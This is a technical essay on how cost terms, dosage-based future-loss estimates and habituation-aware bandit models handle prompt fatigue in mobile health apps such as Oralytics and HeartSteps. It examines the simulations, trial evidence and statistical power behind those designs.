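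Unlike shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, a cost makes an agent that already looks ahead count the same harm twice. Suppose a tired user still gains 16 seconds from a prompt. Constant prompting is then the best policy, and the exact cost is 12.6 seconds. A one-step learner given this cost correctly keeps prompting, since 16 is more than 12.6. A planner given the same cost would calculate with gains of 17.4 seconds for a rested user and 3.4 for a tired one, and would start letting tired users rest. Anyone who replaces the bandit in such an app with a planner should therefore remove the cost.

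The cost term also influences the learner for longer than potential-based shaping does. Wiewiora (2003) proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial estimates of long-run value already include the potential. Shaping therefore acts like a change to the learner's starting estimates, which later data can correct. The cost term is part of every reward, so more data only makes the learner more certain of estimates that include it.

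Neither method avoids the need to know the future. As *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, the choice Φ = V is circular, because a designer would need the optimal solution in order to help the learner find it. The exact cost has the same problem, so in practice both the potential and the cost are guesses. Sun and colleagues calculate how much a bad guess can hurt. If the potential is wrong by ε, there are environments in which one-step choice falls short of the best policy by an amount on the order of

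$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

The multiplier is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Looking k steps ahead replaces γ with γ to the power k in this formula, so with five steps and γ = 0.9 the multiplier is about 1.4. These multipliers are worst cases. In the two-state example, the designer can set the cost 9 seconds too low or 15 seconds too high without any loss.

### Where the equivalence fails

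The derivation assumes that the learner compares the advantage with the exact cost, but the linear model in Oralytics smooths out the cost's sudden steps. The resulting error can be large. Suppose a prompt always adds 10 seconds, the cost is 100 above a dosage of 0.5 and zero otherwise, and the data cover all dosages from 0 to 1 evenly, with the same prompting probability throughout. The designer wants prompts up to a dosage of 0.5. But the straight line that best fits the cost is

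$$150 \times \text{dosage} - 25$$

which passes 10 seconds at a dosage of about 0.23, so the learner turns against prompting at less than half the intended dosage. Below about 0.17, the fitted cost is negative and makes prompts look better than they are.

Sorg shows that the optimal value function fully corrects for a short horizon if the agent calculates everything else exactly. If a planner also relies on a small sample of possible futures, its estimates are noisy, and Sorg found that other rewards can then do better than any potential-based one. The Oralytics learner has a short horizon, noisy estimates and limits on its prompting probability, so even the exact η might not be the cost that produces the most brushing.

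The exact cost also depends on what the agent will do later. Tiring a user does no harm if the app never prompts them again. If the app will prompt with probability p at every later decision, whatever the user's state, the future loss from a prompt in the example is 22.5p seconds. This is 22.5 seconds for constant prompting and 11.25 seconds for the coin-flip schedule that the trial used as a fallback. If p is below about 0.22, the loss is less than 5 seconds, and it makes sense to prompt even a tired user. A hand-set cost stays fixed even as the agent learns and its policy changes.

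At the last decision there is no future to harm, so η is zero and the best choice is to prompt even a tired user. Working backwards from the end of the example, still with γ = 0.9, gives these exact costs:

| Decisions still to come | Exact cost in seconds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 8.2 |
| Very many | 14.2 |

The cost varies because a tired user with one decision left has no time to recover and benefit from a later prompt, while one with two decisions left can rest and then get a good prompt. A constant cost of 14 is still right at every decision except the last, where it loses 5 seconds out of a possible 2,105. The error would be larger if users took weeks to recover, because η would then decline over the last weeks of the study. But a team that cares how people brush after the study ends has a reason to keep the cost to the end.

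Prompts may also help people form a habit. The future can then be better after a prompt than after a rest, which makes η negative. Trella and colleagues allow only costs of zero or more, so their cost term cannot represent this benefit. This limitation does less harm than it might seem to if, as they assume, a prompt never worsens the next session, because a one-step learner without a cost then prompts readily anyway.

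Restricting the cost to zero or more does matter when an action hurts now and helps later. Suppose each prompt takes 2 seconds off the next session but adds half a second to every session after that. With γ = 0.9, the later gains are worth 4.5 seconds, so the app should prompt, but no cost of zero or more on prompting will make a one-step learner prompt. The lane change in Jain and colleagues' simulation has the same structure, and their surrogate handled it by penalising the car for staying in its lane. An app could likewise penalise not prompting, or add a bonus for prompting.

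A positive cost can also be too high if the designer overlooks a delayed benefit. In the example of tired and fresh users, if each prompt also adds 2 seconds to every session after the next one, the exact cost falls from 14.2 to 4.5 seconds. This is just below what a prompt gains from a tired user, so constant prompting becomes the best policy. A designer who considered only fatigue and set the cost at 14 seconds would make the app withhold half of the prompts it should send.

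## Did the cost term help, in simulation and in the trial?

The cost term improved brushing in simulations, but the simulated users tired of prompts in exactly the way the term's designers expected. The clinical trial can't show whether real users do, because every participant had the same learner with the same cost term.

### How the team built simulated users

Trella and colleagues modelled ordinary brushing on real records but assumed the effect of a prompt, because nobody in the earlier studies had received one.

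For ordinary brushing, they fitted a separate model to each of the 13 people then in ROBAS 3. Each model first draws whether the person brushes at all, then how long they brush. This is a zero-inflated Poisson model, which suits data in which almost half the values are zero. Both draws depend on things like the time of day, the previous day's brushing and how far into the study the person is.

In the simulation, a prompt makes a user more likely to brush and lengthens the session. The team set the size of these effects to roughly match how strongly features such as the weekend influenced brushing in the fitted models. The effects vary between users but are never negative. By the formulas in the appendix to Trella and colleagues, a typical prompt halfway through the study multiplies the odds of brushing by 2.1 and the length of the session by 1.25. For someone who would have brushed half the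 time, for 120 seconds, this raises the expected brushing time from 60 seconds to 102, which is a large effect for a phone notification.

The simulated users then tire of prompts when their dosage is above 0.8, or above 0.5 if their recent brushing averages more than 111 seconds. From the next decision on, the simulation multiplies the effect of prompts on that user by a factor E. If the user is still over the limit a week later, it multiplies the effect by E again. Otherwise, the user recovers completely.

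The team tried E = 0.8, 0.5 and 0. Even at 0.8, the mildest setting, a user who is over the limit at five checks in a row keeps only 33% of their original response, and after nine such checks only 13%. At E = 0, prompts stop working until the user has recovered.

### The search for cost weights

The cost term has two weights, ξ₁ for users who brush well and ξ₂ for everyone. Trella and colleagues tried each at ten values from 0 to 180 seconds, which gives 100 pairs. They ran 100 simulated trials for every combination of pair and value of E, or 30,000 in all. Each trial had 72 users and 140 decisions per user. They drew the 72 users from the 13 models with replacement, so they used each real person's model for five or six simulated users on average.

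They scored each pair on brushing quality alone. One score was the average over users. The other was the 25th percentile, which shows how the worse-off users fared. The results are in the form of heat maps, and their colour scales give these approximate ranges across the 100 pairs:

| Habituation factor E | Average user (seconds per session) | 25th percentile (seconds per session) |
|---|---|---|
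| 0.8 (mild) | 99 to 105 | 72 to 86 |
| 0.5 | 86 to 98 | 60 to 80 |
| 0 (severe) | 84 to 96 | 60 to 76 |

The ordinary bandit, which has both weights set to zero, did worst on all six heat maps. The low end of each range is therefore roughly the ordinary bandit's result, and the high end is the result with the best weights. At E = 0.5, the difference is about 12 seconds for the average user. The ROBAS 3 users averaged about 77 seconds without any prompts, so in this simulation the cost term more than doubled the gain from prompting.

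Even a weight of 180 seconds beat no cost. In the two-state example, a cost that was far too high did worse than no cost and lost the whole benefit of prompting. The results differ because the example applied its cost to every prompt, while the Oralytics cost applies only above a threshold. Users with a low dosage therefore still get prompts, however large the weights are.

The best weights rose with the severity of habituation. When habituation was mild, the average user did best with ξ₁ at zero. Trella and colleagues think this is because good brushers then lost so little responsiveness that extra prompts were worth it. Users at the 25th percentile also did best with ξ₁ at zero. They rarely brushed well enough for that part of the cost to apply, so a positive ξ₁ did nothing for them directly. No single pair of weights was best in every case, so the team chose 100 for both as a compromise.

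### The simulation shares the designers' beliefs

The most serious problem with this test is that the habituation rule and the cost term use the same thresholds and the same one-week averages, so the simulated users tire at exactly the dosages where the designers expected real users to. No simulated user tires at a dosage of 0.3, needs a month to recover, or forms a habit because of the prompts.

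Every simulated user also tires of prompts to some degree, so none has E = 1. For people who don't tire, the cost can only do harm, since it withholds prompts that would have helped. The poor result for zero cost therefore depends on the assumption that every user habituates. The team showed that if they were right about when people tire, their learner would run into habituation less often with a cost than without one.

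That is still worth knowing, because a cost with the right thresholds could have failed for several reasons. The learner's model was a simplification of the simulated users. By design, it used different features from the ones that generated their brushing, and it couldn't represent the sudden steps in the cost. The learner also had to learn the penalty from very noisy rewards within one study. And the thresholds don't determine how large the penalty should be, which the search was meant to find.

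The cost term also doesn't match the true future loss, even in the simulation. The prompt that takes a user over the threshold does the damage, but the cost term penalises the prompts after it instead.

Strict alternation between prompting and resting shows the mismatch between the cost term and the habituation rule. A good brusher's dosage rises just above 0.5 after each prompt and falls back below it before the next one. The cost applies only when a prompt is sent above the threshold, so this schedule incurs none. The habituation rule, as Trella and colleagues describe it, doesn't require a prompt at that moment, so it counts this user as over the limit week after week, and the user still habituates. The learner's crude linear model may help here, since it spreads some of the penalty to users just below the threshold.

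A harder test would draw each simulated user's thresholds and recovery time at random and include some users who never tire. It would show how wrong the designers' assumptions about users can be before the cost term does more harm than good.

All the simulated learners were bandits, so the comparison doesn't show whether a learner with an explicit model of the dynamics would have done better or worse. The team also didn't report results for a simple cap on prompts. In this simulation, keeping everyone's dosage below 0.5 would have prevented habituation entirely, without a cost term or any tuning.

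### A second search, with weaker prompts

For the final design, Trella and colleagues repeated the search with more cautious assumptions. ROBAS 3 now had data from 31 people, who skipped 53% of their sessions. They cut the assumed strength of prompts to a quarter or an eighth of the strength of the other features. A prompt then added about 8 to 19 seconds on average, in line with what their domain experts expected.

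The new version also reversed two assumptions about when prompts work and on whom. In the 2022 formulas, prompts worked better later in the study and on people who had brushed well the day before. This made the cost term look more useful, because responsiveness was most valuable in the last weeks, when an over-prompted user would have lost most of it. Prompts now work best early in the study and on people who brush poorly. The habituation rule stayed the same.

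The new search covered twelve simulated worlds, which combined two strengths of prompt, three values of E, and two kinds of model for ordinary brushing, one with a trend over the study and one without. The choice of weights now mattered much less. Average brushing differed by about 1 to 3 seconds per session between the best and worst pairs of weights, compared with 6 to 12 in the first search.

This is to be expected, because habituation in these simulations reduces only the effect of prompts, so it can do little harm when prompts have little effect. The tighter limits on the prompting probability (0.2 to 0.8) probably contributed too, because they kept the learner from prompting anyone too often.

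The team lowered the weights from 100 and 100 to 80 and 40, mainly because of the pilot study. One can check what this did in simulation, since Trella and colleagues give results for both pairs in the same worlds. These are the averages for the worlds without a trend:

| Strength of prompts | E | Weights 100 and 100 | Weights 80 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| One quarter | 0.5 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
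| One quarter | 0.8 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| One eighth | 0 | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| One eighth | 0.5 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| One eighth | 0.8 | 66.5 | 67.0 |

The lower weights did slightly better in eleven of the twelve worlds, but never by more than 0.6 seconds. Each average has a standard error of about half a second, so some of this could be chance. The largest gains came at E = 0.8, which makes sense because a heavy penalty is least useful when people hardly tire.

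The estimated benefit of the cost term depends heavily on how strong the designers assume prompts to be. The term looks essential with the strong prompts used in the first search, but with prompts of the strength that the experts thought realistic, the estimated gain is a second or two of brushing.

### What the trial can and can't show

The 79 participants were patients at dental clinics of the University of California, Los Angeles. A software fault ruined seven participants' data, so the analyses cover the other 72.

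Trella and colleagues report that participants skipped 48% of their sessions and averaged 131 seconds in the rest. Counting skipped sessions as zero, the average was about 69 seconds, compared with 63 for the 31 people in ROBAS 3, who got no prompts. This comparison can't show that Oralytics, let alone its cost term, caused the difference, because the two studies had different participants.

Nobody in the trial had a learner without the cost term, so there is no group to compare with. The learner sent few prompts, with dosage below 45% most of the time, but dosage might have been just as low without the cost term because the learner was built to prompt only 30% of the time when it expected no benefit.

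*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the trial's safeguards, reports that the staff's checks on the number of prompts never found a problem with the learner. This is again weak evidence that the cost term helped, because the cap of 0.8 on the prompting probability would have prevented most excesses anyway. The one incident with the number of prompts involved too few of them. Early in the trial, a fault outside the learner sent some participants blank schedules, and staff noticed that very few people were due to receive any prompts.

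In the published re-analysis of the trial data, Trella and colleagues tested other design choices but didn't vary the cost. They compared a learner that pools everyone's data with one that doesn't, and looked at how often the backup procedures had been needed. On four days the learner's server was down, and each time 23 or 24 people got prompts from an older schedule on their phones.

The designers could have tested the cost term better with the same tools. For the pooling comparison, they built a new simulation from the trial, with one model for each of the 72 participants. Each model lets the effect of a prompt depend on the user's dosage, and the strength of that dependence comes from the participant's own data. Using this simulation would remove the worst of the circularity, because simulated users would tire as the data suggest and not as the designers assumed. Rerunning the trial in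 it with both weights at zero would test the cost term much better than anything in the earlier searches did. The test would still be limited, because there are only 140 noisy observations per person and the models don't allow a prompt to make the next session worse.

### What did the learner learn?

Trella and colleagues also asked whether the learner's estimates of when prompts work reflected a real pattern. Such estimates can drift up or down by chance, particularly when the learner's own random choices determine what data it gets.

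The researchers considered 16 states, each combining the time of day (morning or evening), recent brushing (poor at 28 seconds or good at 100), dosage (low at 20% or moderate at 45%), and whether the person had opened the app the day before. For each state, they tracked the learner's estimated advantage of prompting, divided by its uncertainty, through the weekly updates of the real trial. They then altered the simulated participants so that prompts had no average effect in that state, and simulated the trial 500 times. If the real estimates moved well outside the range of the simulated ones, they were unlikely to be due to chance.

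Three of the states show the possible outcomes:

| Time | Recent brushing | Dosage | Opened app the day before | The learner's estimate | Likely to be luck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Prompting helps | No |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Prompting doesn't help | No |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Prompting helps | Yes |

The last row shows why the test is useful. The learner's estimate for that state rises steadily, which looks just like learning on a plot, but the same pattern appeared in trials where prompts had no effect in that state.

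The result for good brushers is harder to interpret. The learner trains on quality minus the cost, so its estimated advantage for a prompt combines the prompt's effect on brushing with the penalty the designers set. Suppose prompts add 10 seconds to brushing quality in some group of similar states, and one in eight of those prompts carries the 80-second penalty. The average penalty is then also 10 seconds, so the learner estimates no advantage from prompting.

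Over the whole trial, the distortion was probably smaller than that. The 80-second cost applies only when brushing is good and the dosage is high, and each condition was met at fewer than a quarter of decisions. If the two conditions were unrelated, both were met at fewer than one decision in sixteen, so the average penalty was less than 5 seconds per prompt.

But the penalty isn't spread evenly, and the linear model carries some of it over to states near the thresholds. Of the 16 states, those with 100 seconds of brushing and a 45% dosage are closest to the penalised region. They include the state where the learner estimated that prompts don't help. The cost in that state is zero, so any penalty in the estimate comes from the penalised region nearby. The same effect can make prompts look too good at the other extreme, among poor brushers with few recent prompts, where the learner estimated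 that prompts do help.

The resampling gives some protection against this. If the simulated trials applied the same cost, as rerunning the algorithm would imply, the leak also affects the simulated estimates and can't explain the whole gap between them and the real ones. How well the resampling protects against the leak depends on whether simulated participants crossed the thresholds as often as real ones did.

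The team knows the exact cost of every prompt, so it can add the cost back to the reward and fit the same model to brushing quality alone. The new estimates would describe how the prompts affected brushing, and comparing them with the old estimates would show how much the cost had changed the learner's decisions.

### The follow-up trial

In their 2024 paper, Trella and colleagues left the main, prespecified analysis of the trial for later. They were also redesigning the algorithm for a second phase, a randomised controlled trial due to start in spring 2025. The follow-up trial (registered as NCT07167875) has a planned enrolment of 230 people.

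A trial of that size is unlikely to show whether the cost term helps, even if it assigned half the participants to a learner without one, because brushing varies so much from person to person. In the simulation built from the first trial, the average participant scored about 70 seconds per session and the 25th percentile was 43, which suggests a standard deviation of around 40 seconds. With 115 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-second difference. In the second search, the estimated benefit of well-chosen weights was only 1 to 3 seconds, and the same chance of detecting a 3-second difference would require about 2,800 people per group. Adjusting for how well each person brushed beforehand would reduce that number considerably, but probably not to 115.

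The assumption behind the cost term, that prompts work less well on people who have recently had many, is easier to test. The first trial randomised every prompt, so analysts can compare the effect of a prompt at high and low dosage within the same group of people. With 10,080 decisions and noise of about 62 seconds per session, a rough calculation gives that comparison a standard error of 2.6 seconds. It could therefore detect a 15-second effect falling by half, but not a 5-second effect doing so. It would be less informative about the thresholds, because participants rarely had a dosage above 0.5.

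## What can be done between a fixed cost and a full model?

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks. Its team compared the effect of prompts at high and low dosage and designed a learner based on the result. The learner subtracts an estimate of future harm instead of a fixed cost, and updates that estimate every night. Another approach, from operations research, gives each kind of message an effect that fades with use and recovers with rest. Neither approach fully models how a person changes.

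### Do prompts lose their effect in the field?

In the first HeartSteps trial, 37 healthy but sedentary adults used the app for 42 days. Five times a day, the app sent a walking suggestion with a probability of 0.3. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reports strong evidence that suggestions had less effect on people's step counts the longer they had been in the study. When a person had recently received many suggestions, a new one also appeared to have less effect, and later step counts were lower.

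Because the software sent suggestions at random, the first result reflects a fall in their effect and not just in people's general activity. Repeated prompts may not have caused that fall. Everyone received suggestions at the same average rate, so the number received rose with the days in the study, and a loss of novelty or a change in the weather could produce the same decline. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the trial as showing that effects diminish after repeated prompts.

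The comparison by recent dosage is more specific, since chance largely determined who had recently received many suggestions. However, the team tried several lengths of memory for calculating recent dosage, found a significant relationship when the memory was fairly long, and kept one of those longer settings. With only 37 people, such a search can find a pattern that is due to chance.

In the alcohol app Drink Less, the effect of notifications held steady for a month. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence from HeartSteps, because HeartSteps sent up to 1.5 suggestions a day on average and Drink Less sent about 0.6.

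### The HeartSteps dosage

The second HeartSteps trial lasted 90 days, or 450 decisions per person, and enrolled people with mildly raised blood pressure. The learner's dosage X starts at zero and follows

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \mathbb{1}[\text{the app sent a suggestion since the last decision}]$$

This count also includes the messages the app sends when someone has been sitting for a long time, because those can be a burden too. A person who gets a suggestion at every opportunity approaches a dosage of 20. After a day without any, 77% of the dosage remains, and after a week 17%. The Oralytics average is similar, but it drops everything older than a week.

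### Planning with the dosage alone

Each night the learner plans ahead in a much simplified Markov decision process. Its state consists of the dosage, the context (such as location, recent steps and use of the app), and whether the person is available, since the app shouldn't send anything to someone who is driving. Liao and colleagues assume that context and availability are drawn afresh at every decision, regardless of what the app did before, so only the dosage connects one decision to the next.

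The rule for the dosage is already known, so the learner doesn't have to estimate it. A suggestion takes the dosage from x to 0.95x + 1. Without a suggestion, there is a 0.2 probability that a sitting message takes it to 0.95x + 1. Otherwise it falls to 0.95x.

The reward is the logarithm of the person's steps in the next 30 minutes. The learner predicts it with an action-centred Bayesian regression, the type that Oralytics also uses. Averaging the predictions over all contexts seen so far gives r(x, i, a), the expected reward of action a at dosage x, where i records whether the person is available. The learner then solves a small Bellman equation:

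$$V(x,i) = \max_a \Big[\, r(x,i,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(X',I') \mid x,a\big] \Big]$$

When the person is unavailable, the learner cannot send a suggestion. The learner uses the solution to calculate η(x), the future loss from a suggestion at dosage x. It uses the same formula as for the exact cost, but the result is exact only in the simplified process. The probability of sending a suggestion is the posterior probability that its immediate benefit exceeds η(x), kept between 0.1 and 0.8. Because one person provides little data at first, the learner blends the future values used to calculate η with values calculated from the first trial.

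### What changes relative to the Oralytics cost

The regression has at least 15 weights, about as many as in Oralytics. Planning also requires a second regression, for times when the person is unavailable, and an estimate of how often that happens, but it needs no weights for how the state changes. The bigger difference is that HeartSteps fits everything separately for each person, from at most 450 decisions, while Oralytics pools data across its users.

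HeartSteps leaves the reward unchanged and subtracts η when choosing an action. The cost is therefore not blurred as it is in Oralytics, and the model still estimates a suggestion's effect on steps.

Unlike the Oralytics cost, η can also shrink or change sign in response to data. If a person's steps turn out not to depend on dosage, η shrinks towards zero, though the blend with the first trial slows this. If higher dosage goes with more steps, η can become negative and encourage suggestions.

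In exchange, HeartSteps has to estimate how dosage affects steps, and those estimates are noisy. Its sampling accounts for uncertainty about the immediate effect of a suggestion but treats η as if it were known.

The assumption about context may be a more serious weakness. App use is part of the context, so the planner treats it as unaffected by suggestions. If too many suggestions make someone stop opening the app, η doesn't include the resulting loss. η also depends on past suggestions but not on how the person has been doing, whereas the Oralytics cost rises when a frequently prompted user starts brushing well.

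### How much of the harm does η count?

One suggestion adds 1 to the next dosage, 0.95 to the one after, and so on, for a total of 20 over all later decisions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner counts only

$$\frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 6.2$$

of those 20. If the harm is proportional to the dosage and later suggestions stay the same, η covers less than a third of it.

The team used simulation to choose the discount factor from six values between 0 and 0.95, and 0.9 performed best in all three rounds. A discount factor that undercounts delayed effects can perform best because a shorter horizon makes the estimates less noisy.

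### The HeartSteps tests

In each round, Liao and colleagues used two thirds of the first trial's participants to set the learner's starting beliefs and the remaining third to simulate users. Their learner earned more reward than an ordinary posterior-sampling bandit for 29 of the 37 people. The average gain was about 30 units of log steps over 450 decisions, or roughly 7% more steps in a typical half hour.

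The ordinary bandit lacked both action centering and η, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of η. But the search over discount factors included 0, which switches η off, and never selected it. This suggests that η itself helped, though the paper doesn't report by how much.

The simulation was less circular than the first ones for Oralytics, because the strength of the fading came from people whose data the learner hadn't used. It still shared the learner's other assumptions, including the 0.95 memory and contexts that suggestions don't affect.

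Early data from the second trial showed two problems. One participant responded strongly at first and received many suggestions. The estimated effect began to fall around 10 July, but the probability of sending a suggestion didn't start to drop until 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that η needed to react faster. For another participant, the estimated effect fell below zero, yet the learner kept sending suggestions with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4, which the team considered too high for an app meant for long-term use.

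*Did we personalize?* (2023) analyses a HeartSteps trial with 91 users, in which the learner's state still included the dosage. But a memory of 0.95 may not suit every version of the app. Gazi and colleagues note that the participants, technology and messages changed over four deployments.

Asking people how engaged they feel would measure engagement more directly than counting messages, but surveys are a burden too. In a HeartSteps-based simulation from *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), both surveys and suggestions reduced engagement. A learner that could send surveys did worse at first than one that never sent them, but its total reward grew faster later.

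### Messages that fade and recover

The HeartSteps dosage treats all suggestions alike. By contrast, Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, give each action a separate state x, which measures how fresh it is. They call the model a ROGUE bandit, for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy". In its simplest form, the state of action a follows

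$$x_{a,t+1} = \text{clip}\big(A_a\,x_{a,t} + B_a\,\pi_{a,t} + K_a\big)$$

Here π is 1 if the learner chose the action and 0 if not, and "clip" keeps the result within fixed limits, such as 0 and 1. For an action that tires people, B is negative, so each use lowers the state. K raises it again during rest, and A determines how much of the old state carries over. The expected reward is a known function g(θ, x) of the state x and a quantity θ that is fixed for each action but differs between actions.

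In one of the paper's simulations, an action has A = 0.6, B = −1 and K = 0.5, and its chance of success depends on x as follows:

| Recent history | Freshness x | Chance of success if used now |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rested | 1.00 | 69% |
| Used once | 0.10 | 56% |
| Then rested once | 0.56 | 63% |
| Rested twice | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rested three times | 1.00 | 69% |

The learner has to estimate θ and the starting value of x for each action by maximum likelihood. It runs the equation forward from each possible starting value and picks the combination of θ and starting values that makes the observed rewards most likely. This takes little compute because A, B and K are assumed known and the state has no random noise, so the starting value and the actions determine every later value of x.

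For an app with five kinds of message, the three designs compare like this:

| Design | Set in advance to handle delay | Learned | Plans ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | 6 numbers | 15 weights, shared by all users | No |
| HeartSteps | 4 numbers | At least 22 weights per person, plus how often the person is available | Yes, through dosage only |
| ROGUE, simplest form | 15 numbers (A, B and K for each message) | 10 numbers per person | No |

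ROGUE therefore learns few numbers but needs more knowledge in advance than the fixed cost does. Someone has to supply the speeds of fading and recovery for every message, and possibly for every person.

### Learning which message is freshest

At each decision, the ROGUE learner calculates the highest current reward that is still plausible for each action given the data, then picks the action with the highest value. Mintz and colleagues prove that its expected *regret*, the total reward lost relative to an ideal policy, grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions.

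They tested a tuned version, which the proof doesn't cover, on data from a trial of a weight-loss app. Staff had sent the 30 people in the treatment group one message a day from five categories, such as knowledge or social support. The researchers fitted a ROGUE model to each patient for whom they had data and simulated 1,000 days of messages. The simulated patients took about 1,000 more steps a day with their learner than with the next best algorithm.

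The simulated patients followed the learner's own model, and the learner received their rates of fading and recovery, which it wouldn't have for a new user. The result shows how much this knowledge helps if the model is right. Of the other four algorithms, only one beat choosing messages at random. Random choice gives every message some time to recover, whereas an algorithm that looks for a single best message repeats it until its effect fades.

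### Choosing the best current reward is not planning

The ROGUE learner predicts fading but does not account for how its current choice affects later rewards. The two-state toothbrushing example fits the ROGUE equation with A = 0, B = −1 and K = 1. In that example, even a ROGUE learner with perfect estimates would prompt every time, as the one-step learner does, and collect 725 seconds instead of the possible 2,105.

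That shortfall grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the logarithmic guarantee can't hold against the best possible plan. Mintz and colleagues define regret relative to the best sequence of actions, but their proof works only if the ideal policy also picks the action with the highest current reward. A ROGUE learner that chooses between a prompt and silence would therefore still need a cost on prompting.

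Choosing by current reward works better when the options are similar messages. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, analyse a closely related model, in which people tire of songs or meals and recover. Their satiation level s follows

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + u_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{expected reward} = b - \kappa\, s_t$$

where u is 1 if the learner chose the item, ρ is the share of satiation that remains after each step, b is the reward when fresh and κ is the loss per unit of satiation. Without the noise, s is just ρ times a HeartSteps-style dosage.

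Liu and colleagues prove that if all items have the same b, ρ and κ, and there is no noise, always choosing the item with the highest current reward is optimal. This policy cycles through the items. It can fail when the items are unequal, because letting the favourite recover further before using it again is sometimes better. Silence is an extreme case of an unequal item, since it earns no reward and causes no fatigue.

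They also bound the loss from limited foresight. If the learner plans in blocks of w steps, its total over T steps falls short of the best plan by at most

$$\frac{\kappa\rho\,(1-\rho^{\,T-w})}{(1-\rho)^2}\,\Big\lceil \frac{T}{w} \Big\rceil$$

where κ and ρ are the largest values among the items. With κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 100 steps, the bound is about 200 for w = 1 and about 20 for w = 10. These are worst cases, but they suggest that moderate foresight is enough when satiation fades quickly. To use it with unknown dynamics, the learner must estimate b, ρ and κ for every item, which amounts to fitting a full model.

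### Keeping enough randomness to test the messages

A learner that stops sending messages it considers weak leaves too little data to test those messages after the study. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a posterior-sampling version of the ROGUE learner. The learner's regret provably grows no faster than about T to the power 3/4 over T decisions. At that rate, halving the average loss per decision would take 16 times as many decisions.

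They then set a minimum probability for every action, so that a later test has enough *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a real difference. For A between 0 and 1, the minimum is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1+A}{1-A} + \frac{2\sigma^2 z^2}{N D^2 \Delta^2}\right)$$

Here N is the number of people, σ the standard deviation of the noise, Δ the smallest difference in θ worth detecting, and D the factor by which θ enters the reward. The number z depends on the error rates the researchers accept. The expression in brackets is the average number of times each person must receive each action.

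One of their simulated trials had 15 people, 90 decisions each, three actions and Δ = 1. They aimed for 80% power with a 5% false-positive risk, which makes z² about 10.5. At the least favourable values they allowed, A = 0.9 and σ = 1.5, the bracket is 19 + 3.2, so p_min is about 0.25. The minimums for the three actions together take up 67 of the 90 decisions. If A is 0.5, the bracket is 3 + 3.2 and p_min falls to 0.07.

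Li and colleagues state that the loss from these minimums vanishes as more people join the trial or it gets longer. But in their formula, adding people shrinks only the second part. The first part comes from not knowing how fresh each action was for each person at the start, and every new participant adds another unknown starting value. Only a longer trial makes that part less important.

In this simulation, the learners with minimum probabilities had a power above 0.9 for a single comparison, the level required for 80% power overall. Their average regret was about 0.95 per decision, lower than with purely random choice. Without the minimums, the same learners had even lower regret but missed the power target.

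Li and colleagues also fitted their model to a trial among office workers. Every half hour, the workers got a prompt to stand, a prompt to move or no message. The simulation covered 1,000 decisions, which is about 12 working weeks (the paper says one month). The new learner gained nearly a minute of standing per half hour over the next best algorithm, which must mean the best one outside the ROGUE family, since the earlier ROGUE learner did almost the same. With minimum probabilities, the ROGUE learners again met the power target and had less regret than random choice.

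The purely artificial test of the new learner is less relevant to tired users. The paper describes drawing A, B, K and the weight of x in the reward at random between 0 and 1. B is therefore never negative, so using an action makes it stronger, the opposite of habituation.

The power calculation is also limited to θ, the part of a message's effect that neither fades nor recovers, while the reward people get depends on x as well. A prompt to stand could have a clearly higher θ than no message and still achieve little for someone who receives it every half hour.

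## When is a full model of the dynamics worth its extra parameters?

A full model of the dynamics predicts how each action changes a person, so a planner can calculate a prompt's delayed effects instead of relying on a guessed cost term. However, the learner has more to estimate. How much more depends mostly on how much the model's designers are willing to assume. Trella and colleagues decided against such a model for Oralytics because brushing is noisy and each user provides only 140 decisions. Pulick and colleagues argue for one in longer treatment programmes, and their model has only ten parameters.

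### What a general model would have to learn

The most general model treats every combination of features as a separate state and learns the probability of moving from each state to each other one. The trial version of Oralytics describes a situation by the time of day, recent brushing, dosage, and whether the user opened the app the day before. Suppose a designer divides recent brushing and dosage into three levels each. The other two features have two values each, which makes 36 states. For each state and action, the probabilities of the 36 possible next states must add up to 1, so 35 of them are free. With two actions, the number to learn is

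$$36 \times 2 \times 35 = 2{,}520$$

The bandit in the 2022 design learned 13 weights. A study with 72 users yields about 10,000 observed transitions, or about four for each free transition probability in a full model. A separate model for each user would have about two observations for each pair of state and action. Dosage in the trial was mostly below 45%, so the high-dosage states, where burden matters most, would have the fewest observations.

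Noise makes the effects of prompts harder to estimate from one user's data. If the standard deviation is about 60 seconds per session, an estimate of a prompt's average effect from 140 decisions has a standard error of about 10 seconds, which is about the size of the effect the experts expected. Planning also requires an estimate of how the effect changes with dosage, and the standard error of that comparison is about 20 seconds.

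But 2,520 overstates the problem. Evening always follows morning, so half of the next states are impossible and the count falls to 1,224. Dosage and recent brushing are also running averages with known formulas. If the designer keeps them as numbers, the next dosage can be calculated from the action, and the next brushing average from a brushing score that the bandit already predicts. The main thing left to learn about how the state changes is when people open the app. Gazi and colleagues describe factored MDPs, which use known causal links to split up the transitions in this way. They know of no live system that has used a causal diagram to learn faster, though the HeartSteps planner uses a similar shortcut for dosage.

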